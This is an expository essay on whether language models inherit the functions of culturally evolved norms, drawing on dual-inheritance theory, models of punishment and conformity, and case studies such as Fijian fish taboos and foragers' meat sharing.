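# Whether Language Models Inherit the Functions of Culturally Evolved Moral Norms

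## What it means for a model to learn a norm and its function

Large language models learn to write from enormous quantities of human text, which is full of norms such as keeping your promises, waiting your turn, and feeding your guests before yourself. Many researchers who study culture think that some norms spread because they helped the groups that held them, and that people could follow such norms for generations without knowing how they helped. A model trained on this text might learn a norm along with its function, or it might learn little more than the norm's wording. Finding out which requires experiments and some agreement about what "learning a norm" would mean.

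### Norm, function and surface form

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour that a group upholds by approval and sanction. The term covers more than morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts both rules against theft and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation as norms, and lists sanctions ranging from a disapproving look to gossip, ostracism and violence.

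A norm differs from a shared habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would do whatever they expected of their neighbours. A norm can also exist when hardly anyone is seen to obey it. The same entry cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, an East African people, among whom starving hunters hunted alone to avoid having to share a kill, which they would have had no reason to do if nobody held the norm of sharing.

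A norm's function is the effect that explains why the norm spread or persisted, whether or not anyone knows of it. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which any useful effect counts. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) distinguishes a thing's "proper function", which explains why it is there, from its "role function", which is what it does in some present setting. Someone can use a knife as a screwdriver, which gives it that role function, but this use doesn't explain why knives exist. Here, "function" on its own means proper function.

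In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever effect accounts for its being there. The essay *Functional explanation* repeats a well-known counterexample, in which a pebble in a stream props up a rock and the rock keeps the pebble from washing away. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, but propping up the rock doesn't seem to be its function. The pebble lacks a history of selection, in which things of a kind survive or multiply because of what they do. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa require such a history for any proper function, and they argue that a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient to supply one. For a norm, the history might be that groups with the norm prospered and other groups copied them.

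The surface form of a norm is its wording and its usual applications, apart from what it achieves.

People can usually give a reason for following a norm, but that reason may have little to do with the norm's function. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, the sociologist Merton (1957) insisted that motive and function vary independently. His example was the Hopi rain ceremonies, which meteorologists agree do not produce rain. Merton thought the ceremonies might still strengthen the group by regularly bringing its scattered members together. He called the effects that people intend "manifest" functions and those that they neither intend nor recognise "latent" functions.

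The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a similar case in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019). Among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari, the father names a newborn, and a norm encourages him to name the child after one of his own parents. The Ju/'hoansi believe that sharing a name helps the grandparent's essence live on. Henrich proposes that the practice ties the father's relatives to a child whose paternity they cannot be sure of. For instance, the grandfather's daughter will call a baby named after him "father". Someone who knew only the stated reason would not know that the norm had anything to do with paternity.

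A norm's function also does not justify it morally. Merton quotes the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who observed in 1918 that hostility to a lawbreaker unites a community in shared aggression. If Mead was right and public punishments persisted partly for this reason, then unity was one of their functions, but it would not justify punishing an innocent person. Some norms may have no function. The entry on *Social Norms* warns against inferring a function from the fact that a norm exists, and it cites norms that discriminate against women and minorities as examples of existing norms that are harmful or inefficient.

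### The meat-sharing rule

In many foraging societies, a hunter who kills a large animal must share it with the rest of the camp. One proposed function of this rule is insurance. Hunting is unpredictable, and one family can't eat a large carcass before it spoils. A hunter who shares his meat can eat someone else's when his own hunt fails.

If each hunter comes home with nothing on a fraction *p* of days, and the hunters' luck is independent, then *n* hunters who pool their catches all fail together on a fraction *pⁿ* of days. Gurven and Jaeggi (2015), in *Food Sharing*, consider six foragers who each fail 60% of the time. Each would go without food on 60 days in 100 alone, but on fewer than five if they all pooled their catches (0.6⁶ is about 4.7%). Pooling evens out the supply without raising the average amount anyone eats.

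The formula also shows roughly how much the benefit depends on local conditions. According to Gurven and Jaeggi, Hadza hunters in Tanzania kill large game on only 4% of their excursions. With those odds, six hunters who relied on large game alone would have none on 78% of days, and a group would need about 75 hunters to match the protection in the first example.

The sharing can be very selective. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues followed Ache bands through 81 days of foraging and recorded about 5,500 instances of someone eating (*Food Sharing among Ache Hunter-Gatherers of Eastern Paraguay*, 1984). When men ate meat, it came from their own kills only 5.4% of the time, less than half the rate expected if meat were divided at random. When women ate small gathered foods such as fruit and larvae, they had collected the food themselves 39% of the time. The Ache stored almost nothing and ate most of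 their food within a day of getting it.

All of this fits the insurance account, but anthropologists dispute whether insurance is why foragers share meat. Hawkes (1993), in *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work*, argues that the evidence from three much-studied peoples, including the Ache and Hadza, does not support it. The rule is still a useful example because its wording is short and its proposed function is specific enough to calculate with.

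### How a language model is made

Developers make a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a very large collection of text from web pages, books and other sources. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across trillions of tokens.

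Learning to predict text can teach a model something about norms, because predicting well takes a good deal of knowledge about what the text describes. Suppose an ethnography contains the words "the hunter carried the antelope back to camp and". A model that predicts well will assign more probability to continuations in which people divide the meat. Its score for that prediction is the same whether it internally represents something about risk and spoilage or only the fact that sentences of this sort tend to end this way.

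A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so developers use a second stage, post-training, to shape its conduct and make it a useful assistant. They may train it on examples of good replies or towards the kinds of replies people prefer when shown pairs. They may also train it towards replies that fit a written set of principles, sometimes called a constitution. In *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Hadfield (2025) criticises the assumption behind the last two methods that values sit in people's heads or in documents, and that developers extract them and put them into a model. Hadfield argues that norms come from a continuing social process of judging and punishing, so a list of them is out of date or incomplete as soon as someone writes it.

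Neither pretraining nor training on raters' preferences directly measures whether a group that followed a norm did better for it. When a camp's sharing rule worked badly, people went hungry, but when a model represents the rule badly, it predicts some sentences a little less well or a rater prefers a different reply. Models may still learn the functions of norms, but they would have to do so indirectly, for example from what people write about hunger or from raters' concern for consequences.

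### Four things a model might do with a norm

Saying that a model has learned the meat-sharing rule could mean that the model can state the rule, explain its purpose, adjust it when circumstances change, or produce its effect when many agents act on it. Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others, so each needs its own test.

It is easy to test whether a model can state a norm, but a model can pass by learning only the norm's wording. For example, when asked what an Ache hunter should do with a peccary, a model that has seen a few sentences of ethnography can reply that he should share it.

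It is hard to test whether a model can explain a norm, because some explanations fit any norm. "Sharing strengthens the bonds of the community" would apply equally well to a rule about gathered fruit, so it doesn't explain why the Ache share meat much more widely. A better question is why the rule applies more strongly to one food than to another. A model that cites unpredictable catches, spoilage and carcass size has at least connected the rule to the facts that matter in the insurance account. But anthropologists have published that account many times, so a model could reproduce the explanation as readily as the rule.

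That is a reason to test whether the model's advice changes when the circumstances do. Suppose every household in the camp acquires a freezer. Each family can now store meat from a good week for a bad one, so it has much less need for insurance. Or suppose all the hunters depend on one migrating herd, so that they succeed and fail together. The formula no longer applies, because it assumed that each hunter's luck was independent, and sharing within the camp gives little protection when nobody has meat. Sharing with a distant camp would protect them better. A model that had learned only the surface form would give the same advice in all these cases, since each still involves a hunter and a large animal.

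Real foragers do adjust how they share food. Gurven and Jaeggi report that the Ache share the same kinds of game differently on foraging treks than in their larger permanent settlement. They also conclude that no single explanation accounts for all food sharing, so the right response to the freezers may well be to loosen the rule rather than drop it. Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a rule before knowing why it was introduced, applies as much to a model adjusting a norm as to a human reformer.

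The remaining test concerns a group, because no hunter can produce insurance alone. Six software agents could each manage one household's food in a simulated camp, with the same 60% failure rate as before. If all six pool their catches, they go without food on 4.7% of days. If three keep their catches, the three who still pool go without on 21.6% of days. All six agents might be able to recite the rule, explain how it provides insurance and reason correctly about freezers, and the camp could still go hungry because some of them made an exception on a good day.

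Compliance may not be enough either. Norms last because people enforce them, and Hadfield argues that anyone trying to understand a normative system should look at what its members punish. Hadfield describes two forager rules that work as a pair: everybody should help, and anybody in camp when there is food gets to eat. Agents that learned the food-sharing rule but never objected to idleness would soon be feeding free riders. Testing one agent's answers to questions would not reveal this problem.

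The four need not be learned in a fixed order. People routinely produce the effect of a norm without being able to explain it, as Henrich supposes the Ju/'hoansi do when they name their children. A model could in principle do the same, sharing reliably in a simulated camp but explaining poorly why it shares. A model's failure to explain a norm therefore doesn't show that the function has been lost. Without the explanation, though, the model may be unable to tell when the norm has stopped working.

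### Why the answer matters in practice

Learning a norm's surface form may not be enough for a model, because models advise people whose situations differ from anything in the ethnographies and increasingly carry out tasks as agents. Surface form might be enough if models applied norms only in their original settings, just as people in a foraging camp can divide an antelope without a theory of insurance.

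Suppose five freelance photographers ask a model whether they should pool their fees. A norm worded in terms of large game doesn't cover their case, but its proposed function still applies, since each of them has an unpredictable income and their slow periods probably don't coincide. Good advice would also account for the fact that money, unlike meat, doesn't spoil, so each photographer could save alone, up to a point.

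Hadfield gives the example of an image generator that applies a norm outside the setting it was meant for. Given the rule that it is bad to draw only white men, the generator produces the wrong pictures when asked for German soldiers in 1943. A graphic designer with the same commission would know better or ask what the pictures were for, because a history lesson and a stage musical call for different casts. The designer has what Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to work out from observation which norms a community enforces and to act on them. Hadfield wants developers to build this ability into models instead of filling them with lists of norms. This goal is demanding and overlaps only partly with understanding what norms do, since one can learn what a community punishes without learning what the punishment achieves.

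When one hunter in a human camp has an odd idea of what sharing requires, the others can correct him. AI agents that run on copies of the same model are likely to share the same odd idea. If the model has learned a norm's wording without its function, the agents may all apply it wrongly in the same new situation, leaving none of them in a position to object.

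## How cultural selection gives norms functions that nobody designed

A norm has a proper function only if some process of selection kept it for what it does. Dual-inheritance theory is one account of how norms were selected without anyone deliberately breeding them. It holds that human behaviour evolves through two interacting systems of inheritance, genes and culture. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, credit Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman with publishing the first mathematical models of cultural inheritance in 1981. Boyd and Richerson published their own book in 1985.

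### Selection without understanding

According to the theory, each generation learns habits and norms from parents, peers and other people, lives by them, and passes on a slightly different set. Selection requires variation, which comes from copying mistakes and deliberate changes. It also requires learners to copy some variants more than others, and to copy closely enough for small improvements to add up.

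*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how Inuit hunters in West Greenland developed a kayak keel partly by accident. They could not fire guns from their kayaks because the boats veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried to solve this by attaching a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder. It was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but badly, and hid their crude rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. This unintentionally steadied the kayak enough to shoot from, and fifty years of small changes then produced the modern keel.

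Learners can also spread a useful practice that none of them understands. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. It is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait holding the sinew, so you copy all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. If enough people copy good bows, the plait spreads. Boyd and colleagues think chilli peppers spread in a similar way in the meat dishes of the Americas. The peppers probably protected people from germs in their food, and people came to like them without knowing this.

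The copying has to be selective. People who only imitate save themselves the trouble of working things out, and while they are rare they do well by using other people's discoveries. As they multiply, they increasingly copy one another, and more of what they copy dates from before the environment changed. Their advantage shrinks until they do no better than people who learn alone, and the population is then no better adapted than it was before anyone imitated. Boyd and colleagues conclude that copying improves a population's adaptation only if it also helps to create useful information, for instance because learners compare several teachers and follow the best.

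### Copying the successful and copying the majority

Payoff-biased learning means preferentially copying people who do well. Let *p* be the share of a population that follows a norm, and suppose that in each round everybody compares themselves with one other person chosen at random. With probability *p*(1 − *p*), a learner who doesn't follow the norm meets someone who does. The reverse meeting is equally likely. If both kinds of learner switched equally often, *p* would stay the same, but payoff-biased learners switch more readily towards whoever is better off. The change in one round is

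Δ*p* = *β* *p*(1 − *p*)(*π*₁ − *π*₂)

where *π*₁ is the average payoff of people who follow the norm, *π*₂ is the average payoff of people who don't, and *β* converts a difference in payoff into a difference in the chance of switching.

If *β*(*π*₁ − *π*₂) is 0.2, a norm that 10% of people follow gains 1.8 percentage points in a round, and one that 50% follow gains 5 points. The norm spreads slowly at first because learners rarely meet anyone who follows it, and slowly again at the end because few people are left to adopt it.

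This works well for bows but badly for norms that require people to give something up, because the equation uses each individual's payoff. A hunter who keeps his own kills and eats everyone else's will be better fed than his neighbours. Payoff-biased learners will copy him, and the sharing rule will decline even if the whole camp ends up hungrier.

Conformist transmission means copying the majority more often than its share of the population would predict. Suppose each learner observes three people, two of whom follow the norm. Someone who copied one of the three at random would adopt it with probability 2/3. A conformist adopts it with probability (2 + *D*)/3, where *D* is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. When only one of the three follows it, the conformist adopts it with probability (1 − *D*)/3. Adding up all the possible trios gives the share in the next round, *p*′:

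*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor is positive when more than half the population follows the norm and negative when less than half does. With *D* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.6, the added term is 0.3 × 0.24 × 0.2, about 0.014, so the share rises to 0.614. With *p* = 0.4, the term has the same size but the opposite sign, so the share falls to 0.386. After 13 rounds, the share that started at 0.6 has risen above 0.9, and the share that started at 0.4 has fallen below 0.1.

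This equation has no payoff term, so two camps with the same climate and the same animals to hunt could end up with opposite rules about meat because of a small initial difference. Conformity alone doesn't give a norm a function. But it makes people within a group more alike while keeping groups different from one another, and selection between groups depends on those differences.

### Selection between groups

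In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that can split evolutionary change into a part that occurs between groups and a part that occurs within them. For groups of equal size it takes this form:

Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*)/*W* + E(*w* Δ*p*)/*W*

Here *p* is the share of a group that follows the norm, Δ*p* is the change in that share within the group, and *P* is the average of *p* over all groups. The group's success, *w*, is the number of people it contributes to the next round per current member, whether by raising children or by winning imitators, and *W* is the average of *w* over all groups. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with a larger share of followers tend to be more successful. E is the average over groups.

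Suppose there are two camps of equal size, and 80% of hunters share their meat in one and 20% in the other. Sharers do worse than non-sharers in their camp, so the proportion of sharers in each camp falls by 5 percentage points per round. But the camp with more sharers is better fed, and its *w* is 1.3 while the other's is 0.7. The between-group term is then +0.09 and the within-group term is −0.05, so sharing rises from 50% to 54% overall even though it becomes less common in each camp.

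If families move between the camps until the shares are 55% and 45%, and success depends on sharing as before, the values of *w* become 1.05 and 0.95. The between-group term drops to 0.0025 while the within-group term remains −0.05, so sharing declines overall. The statistic *F*ST, the variance between groups as a fraction of the total variance, measures how distinct groups are. It falls from 0.36 for the original camps to 0.01 after the migration. *Why cultural distance can promote* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) extends the analysis to other kinds of social interaction, including ones where a behaviour is more advantageous when it is rare. In those interactions, a large distance between groups can also impede outcomes that benefit the group.

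Most evolutionary biologists doubt that selection between groups has changed human genes much, in large part because of migration. Migrants keep their genes when they join a new group, but their norms can change within a few years if their new neighbours are persuasive or strict. Cultural differences between groups can therefore survive migration that would wipe out genetic ones. Cultural group selection is the hypothesis that competition between culturally different groups spread norms that helped the groups holding them.

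A group can win this competition by growing faster than its neighbours, conquering them, or being prosperous enough that they imitate it, and the competition need not involve killing. Richerson and colleagues cite an analysis of wars between clans in Highland New Guinea, which fairly often ended with a clan ceasing to exist, though most of its members survived and joined other clans. They also describe the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment a husband's family makes to the wife's, led to larger tribes than the Dinka had, and larger tribes could raise larger armies. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, absorbing many Dinka. If this account is right, a rule about marriage payments spread partly because it made armies larger, and the families who followed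 it did not need to know that.

### A psychology for learning norms

In dual-inheritance theory, culture also changes genes. In the standard example, after some peoples began to keep dairy animals, natural selection favoured genes that let adults digest lactose. Richerson and colleagues propose that norms changed human genes in a similar way. Once groups had rules and punished people for breaking them, anyone who was bad at learning the rules or controlling their aggression risked exile, execution or a life without a mate. Over many generations, this would favour emotions such as shame and an aptitude for picking up local customs. Groups of such people could sustain more demanding norms, which would strengthen selection for these traits.

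Henrich and Boyd (2001) modeled one version of the argument in *Why People Punish Defectors*. In their model, people who mean to follow a norm sometimes break it by mistake, as when a friend forgets a promise to help you move house. Henrich and Boyd found that once culture had made cooperation and punishment common, genes that made such mistakes slightly rarer would spread under a wide range of conditions.

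Chudek and Henrich call the resulting set of psychological traits norm psychology. On this view, people not only copy behaviour but also infer that a rule exists from what others do and how others react. They internalise the rule, so they follow it even when nobody is watching and feel bad if they don't, and they punish people who break it. For example, a child who hears others in the camp scold an uncle for eating alone learns that he should have shared, which the child couldn't have learned from watching him eat.

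This equipment is useful because it can learn whichever rules the local group has, so it would learn a pointless rule as readily as a valuable one.

### Why a useless norm can last

Suppose a norm requires each member of a group to pay a cost *C* to produce a benefit *B*, which the whole group divides equally. The group has *N* members, of whom a share *p*₁ are willing to punish, and each punisher inflicts a loss *F* on anyone who doesn't comply. Ignoring mistakes, Henrich and Boyd's model gives the difference in payoff between complying and not complying as

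*π*₁ − *π*₂ = *N* *p*₁ *F* − *C*

The benefit *B* cancels because people who comply and people who don't receive the same share of whatever the group produces. (The model leaves out the small part of each person's own contribution that comes back to them.) Suppose that half the members of a camp of 20 are willing to punish, that each of them inflicts a loss of 1 on anyone who refuses to comply, and that complying means a loss of 5. A member who refuses avoids the loss of 5 but loses 10 to punishment. That member ends up 5 worse off than one who complies, whether each act of compliance adds 50 units of food to the common store, adds nothing, or destroys 50.

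Punishing takes effort too, so why would anybody do it? Someone who complies but leaves the punishing to others is better off than a punisher, and payoff-biased learners should copy that person until no punishers remain. Henrich and Boyd's answer combines both kinds of learning in one equation:

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *α*)*β*(*π*₁ − *π*₂) + *α*(2*p* − 1)]

*α* is the weight learners give to the majority relative to payoffs, and *β* now scales the payoff difference to lie between −1 and 1. Without punishment, conformity could sustain costly cooperation only if *α* were above one half. Henrich and Boyd think this is extremely unlikely, because no new practice could ever spread with so much conformity.

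Sustaining punishment takes a far smaller *α*, because punishers have little to do when nearly everybody complies. If each member of the camp of 20 breaks the norm by mistake once in a hundred rounds, an offence occurs about once every five rounds, so people who shirk punishing gain very little. The *α* needed to keep punishment common is roughly *eK*/*F*, where *e* is the rate of mistakes and *K* is what a punisher loses by punishing one offender. With the camp's *e* of 0.01 and a *K* half the size of *F*, that *α* is about 0.005.

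Members might also punish those who fail to punish, and then those who fail to punish the non-punishers. Each further stage multiplies the required *α* by *Ne*, here 0.2, because occasions to punish become rarer. If *Ne* is below 1, any amount of conformity is enough given enough stages. When punishment is stable at the last stage, members do better by punishing at the stage before, and so on back to complying with the original norm, unless complying harms them far more than all the punishers together can.

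Henrich and Boyd assumed that *B* was greater than *C* because they built the model to explain cooperation. The title of a 1992 paper by Boyd and Richerson had already stated the general conclusion that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, quotes a later restatement: if everybody agrees that people must do *X* and punishes those who don't, *X* is stable as long as being punished is worse than doing *X*, and "it is irrelevant whether *X* benefits the group or is socially destructive". *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment can stabilise.

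A norm's survival is poor evidence that the norm is useful. It shows that people did not lose too much by following the norm, given how their neighbours would have treated them for breaking it. To infer that the norm benefits the group, one also has to believe that groups with worse norms lost out to this one, and that there was enough time for this to happen.

The result depends on assumptions that some researchers reject. *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (Fowler, 2005) models people who can opt out. A hunter can join the hunting party, with its rules and its punishers, or hunt alone for a fixed payoff. If joining brings less than hunting alone, people leave, and there is no party left in which to punish anyone. In this model, punishment can sustain only norms that leave people who comply better off than they would be by staying out. This limits which norms can last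 in voluntary ventures, but it is less reassuring about rules of marriage or mourning, where opting out may mean leaving one's family.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions the assumption that real people punish those who fail to punish. Boyd and Richerson had found an equilibrium with substantial cooperation without that assumption, and the paper argues that theorists moved on from it too quickly. Punishment can also reduce cooperation. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found that when they paid third parties to punish, the targets went on to contribute less to others. Alam and Rai's explanation is that the target can no longer tell whether the punisher disapproves or just wants the money.

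These objections narrow the range of bad norms that punishment could preserve, but they don't show that bad norms are rare among surviving norms. Unless they are rare, a norm's survival isn't good evidence that it is useful.

### How much groups have selected norms

Nobody in this debate denies that groups compete, or that some displace others, as farmers did foragers over much of the world. The dispute is over whether conformity and punishment kept groups' norms different for long enough for selection to act on them, and whether competition between groups determined which norms spread.

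Some evidence suggests that cultural differences can last. *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* compares people on either side of the language border in Switzerland. They are nearly identical genetically and in regular contact, but culture still leads them to make some different choices about health and childbearing. According to *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, Handley and Mathew found that herders in north-west Kenya cooperate more with members of other groups whose culture resembles their own. A model in which culturally distinct groups compete predicts this pattern, though people might also find it easier to work with others who share their customs. *Identifying culture as cause* warns that attributing a difference between groups to culture is harder than the theory suggests.

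Smith's review is largely sceptical. People in economic experiments who can learn from others tend to copy those who earn the most, and in games about cooperation those are often the most selfish players. People seldom show the kind of conformity that the models depend on. Some experiments have tested whether people punish norm-breakers indiscriminately or out of self-interest. The results favour self-interest, since people punished when it was likely to make others cooperate with them later.

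Selection between groups may also be too slow to explain some changes in cooperation. Smith cites an estimate that norms take more than 500 years to spread through conflict between groups, while studies of foragers show cooperation changing within a single generation. Societies with a common ancestry also show little tendency to share food in similar ways. If meat sharing does work as insurance, the rule may fit local hunting more because people adjusted it as they went along than because camps that shared slowly replaced those that didn't. Copying a prosperous neighbour is faster than conquest, but Smith doubts that it explains these short-term changes.

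Some norms had designers. In the 1970s the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was overfishing its waters. The villagers spent about ten years on trial and error before settling on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheats easy to catch. They knew what was wrong and what they wanted from the new rules, and they did not need to lose out to a rival village before changing them. Based on cases like this, Smith thinks people usually try to shape norms to suit themselves. Since what is good for a group is often good for its members, the norms tend to be useful.

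Smith also cites a survey of 60 cultures, which found that much the same things counted as moral everywhere, including helping kin, returning favours and being brave. If punishment stabilised norms at random, one would expect more variety. Smith concedes that the variety may be missing because groups with terrible norms have already disappeared.

Cultural group selection is therefore most plausible as an explanation for norms that change slowly and matter in contests between large groups, such as the Nuer's bridewealth customs, and least plausible where people can see that a rule is failing and have the power to change it.

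### Copying or rebuilding

The models so far mostly treat a norm as something that passes from one person to another more or less intact. Dan Sperber, Nicolas Claidière and Olivier Morin dispute this. According to their cultural attraction theory, learners rebuild a norm from incomplete evidence, filling the gaps with intuition and existing beliefs. If you ask someone to copy a hasty sketch of a five-pointed star with one wobbly line, they will probably draw a star without the wobble, because they recognise what the sketch was meant to be. A long chain of people could keep producing stars this way, although none of them copied accurately. As people rebuild ideas many times over, the ideas drift towards forms that people find natural, called attractors.

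If norms spread this way, a hundred villages might have the same rule because people in each village reconstruct it in the same way, whether or not it ever helped anyone. Explaining why the rule "return favours" is everywhere may not require a history of competing groups.

Richerson and colleagues reply that their kind of model can easily include inaccurate copying and transformations of this sort. Boyd and colleagues accept that a bias too weak to detect in one person's decisions can have very strong effects over many generations of learners. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong the shared biases are compared with selective copying.

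Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, put the two into one model. The norm is a number, which could be the percentage of a kill that the hunter keeps. Everybody starts with the same mild leaning towards some value *u*ₚ, and local conditions reward people most at another value, *u*f. The population settles at

*u* = (*a* *u*f + *b* *u*ₚ)/(*a* + *b*)

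where *a* grows with the sharpness of the payoffs and with the number of people each learner observes, and *b* is the strength of the shared leaning. If intuition favours keeping 50%, local conditions favour 10%, and *a* is three times *b*, hunters end up keeping 20%. The group's original custom appears nowhere in the formula. When payoffs make no difference, *a* is zero and everyone drifts to 50%, however conformist they are.

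Rewards and penalties from other people change this. Manning and colleagues also modelled groups whose members reinforce markers of membership, such as styles of dress or speech. Arbitrary differences between these groups arose easily and persisted despite the shared leaning, and a group's past customs affected which customs it ended up with. A group can therefore keep a custom that its members' intuitions don't favour and that brings no benefit from its surroundings, as long as the people who follow it treat one another better.

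## Checking that a particular norm has a function

A group can keep a custom that serves no function, so researchers must first show that a norm has a function before testing whether a model has inherited it. Otherwise the test may penalise a model for failing to learn a function that doesn't exist, or reward it for repeating an untested explanation that scholars favour.

### Four checks

The first step is to look for a measurable effect. If a food taboo prevents illness, people who keep it should fall ill less often than they otherwise would. Many functional explanations stop at this step. The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued that India's ban on killing cows makes economic sense because live cattle supply milk, pull ploughs and produce dung for fuel and building. The anthropologist Mary Douglas thought that food taboos helped remind a people of their group identity. According to Discover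 magazine, her followers might reply that a taboo's benefits do not prove its cause.

Better evidence comes from how well a norm's details fit the problem it is supposed to solve. A taboo that exists to prevent poisoning should cover the poisonous species, exclude the safe ones, and apply most strictly to the people the poison would harm most.

The effect must also have helped the norm to spread or last; otherwise it is only a by-product. For example, mothers who keep the taboo may have healthier children, and younger women may then copy those mothers.

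Finally, the proposed function has to explain the facts better than the alternatives do. People may instead have worked the rule out deliberately, the rule may appeal to a bias they all share, or punishment alone may sustain it.

### Fish taboos in Fiji

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) reports a study of food taboos in three villages on Yasawa Island, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins, which come from a microscopic organism and build up along the food chain to dangerous levels in large predators. Poisoning causes diarrhoea, joint pain and strange sensations, such as a burning feeling from cool water. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% said they had suffered fish poisoning at least once.

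The researchers asked the village mothers about 17 foods; 70 answered about pregnancy and 61 about breastfeeding. At least 87% said that rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle were taboo during pregnancy. These were the five foods the researchers had included because of their toxins. Fewer than 5% reported a taboo on yams, cassava or fruit. Henrich and Henrich add in *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to the study, that when women listed taboos unprompted, none named any of the seven fish that villagers speared most often. Keeping the taboos is a sacrifice, since the forbidden species made up 17% of the spearfishing catch by weight, and villagers prize turtle and moray eel.

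The taboos also loosen during breastfeeding, when mothers need more food. The share of women who reported a taboo on shark fell from 87% during pregnancy to 52% during breastfeeding, and on turtle from 90% to 30%. Shark and turtle are probably the least toxic of the five. Henrich and Henrich admit that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the data.

To estimate the effect, the researchers asked 75 women to recall every poisoning and matched the dates to 269 pregnancies. The women had 7.0 poisonings per 100 women per year when they were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.3 during pregnancy (39% lower) and 2.7 during breastfeeding (61% lower). The study's abstract reports a 30% reduction for pregnancy, which matches the rate of 4.8 in the last 28 weeks. Those weeks are a fairer comparison because many women find the smell of fish disgusting in the first few months and avoid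 fish altogether.

If the taboos account for the whole difference, they prevent about two poisonings per 100 pregnancies, and about one for every four women over all their years of pregnancy and breastfeeding. A woman could hardly notice an effect this small from her own experience. Henrich and Henrich accept that the figures do not prove the taboos are responsible. Almost everyone keeps the taboos, so there is no comparison group of women who ignore them. Pregnant women might be eating less fish for some other reason, though 97% of the women reported craving it.

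Only 4% of women said they had learned any of the taboos from direct experience. Most named their mothers (77%) or grandmothers (61%), and 37% named their mothers-in-law. In two of the villages, 23% also mentioned "wise women", whom people respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. According to the theory, mistakes would slowly accumulate if women learned only from their own families, but a few learners who consult better-informed women are enough to correct them.

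The claim that the taboos spread through wise women is the weakest part of the case. In the third village nobody mentioned wise women, yet the fish taboos were the same. Henrich and Henrich suspect that a resort that opened in 1992 changed whom people there admire, and they expect the taboos to drift over the next few generations. Villagers also seem to choose wise women for their age and reputation for knowing medicinal plants, but this route works only if the women have healthier habits than others, as Henrich and Henrich state in a note. Evidence that the wise women's own families suffered less poisoning would help.

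The women agreed that eating the forbidden species harms the baby, but they disagreed about how. About 68% of mothers could name one or two cases of such harm, though many described the same few incidents, perhaps often secondhand. Someone who knew only those cases would not have avoided rock cod, shark or red snapper.

Plain reasoning could still explain much of what the women avoid. Villagers recognise a category of "poison fish", chiefly barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel. These were also the four fish that 43 people named most often as the cause of their latest poisoning. People could conclude without much cultural evolution that a fish that poisons adults is bad for babies. Sharks and turtles are harder to explain this way, because villagers do not count them as poison fish. They do belong to another category that women avoid, "sliced fish", which are so large that people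 cut them up with bush knives. Size is a rough guide to toxins, but the women did not give this as their reason for avoiding sliced fish.

Some of the taboos fail the checks. During pregnancy, 37% of women avoided octopus and 19% avoided freshwater eel, neither of which carries the toxins. Henrich and Henrich suggest that women who had heard conflicting advice about freshwater eels extended the taboo from moray eels, which villagers see as similar. In support of this, women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the consensus on other foods 87% of the time, compared with 93% for other women. A woman can therefore follow some taboos that protect her baby and others that do nothing, even though they are all worded alike.

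### Bitter manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root whose bitter varieties can release dangerous amounts of cyanide. The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon grow them anyway. *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) suggests that bitter plants yield more because they resist insects or disease.

Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate them into liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two days before baking them into bread. All this takes about a quarter of their day. The process is a technique more than a norm, although people comment on how well a woman makes her bread.

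Nobody disputes that this kind of processing removes cyanide. *Quantificação de cianeto total nas etapas de processamento das farinhas de mandioca* reports that cyanide in one Brazilian flour fell from 297 milligrams per kilogram early in the soaking to 64 after four days, 36 after pressing and 9 in the finished flour, which is below the World Health Organization's safe level of 10.

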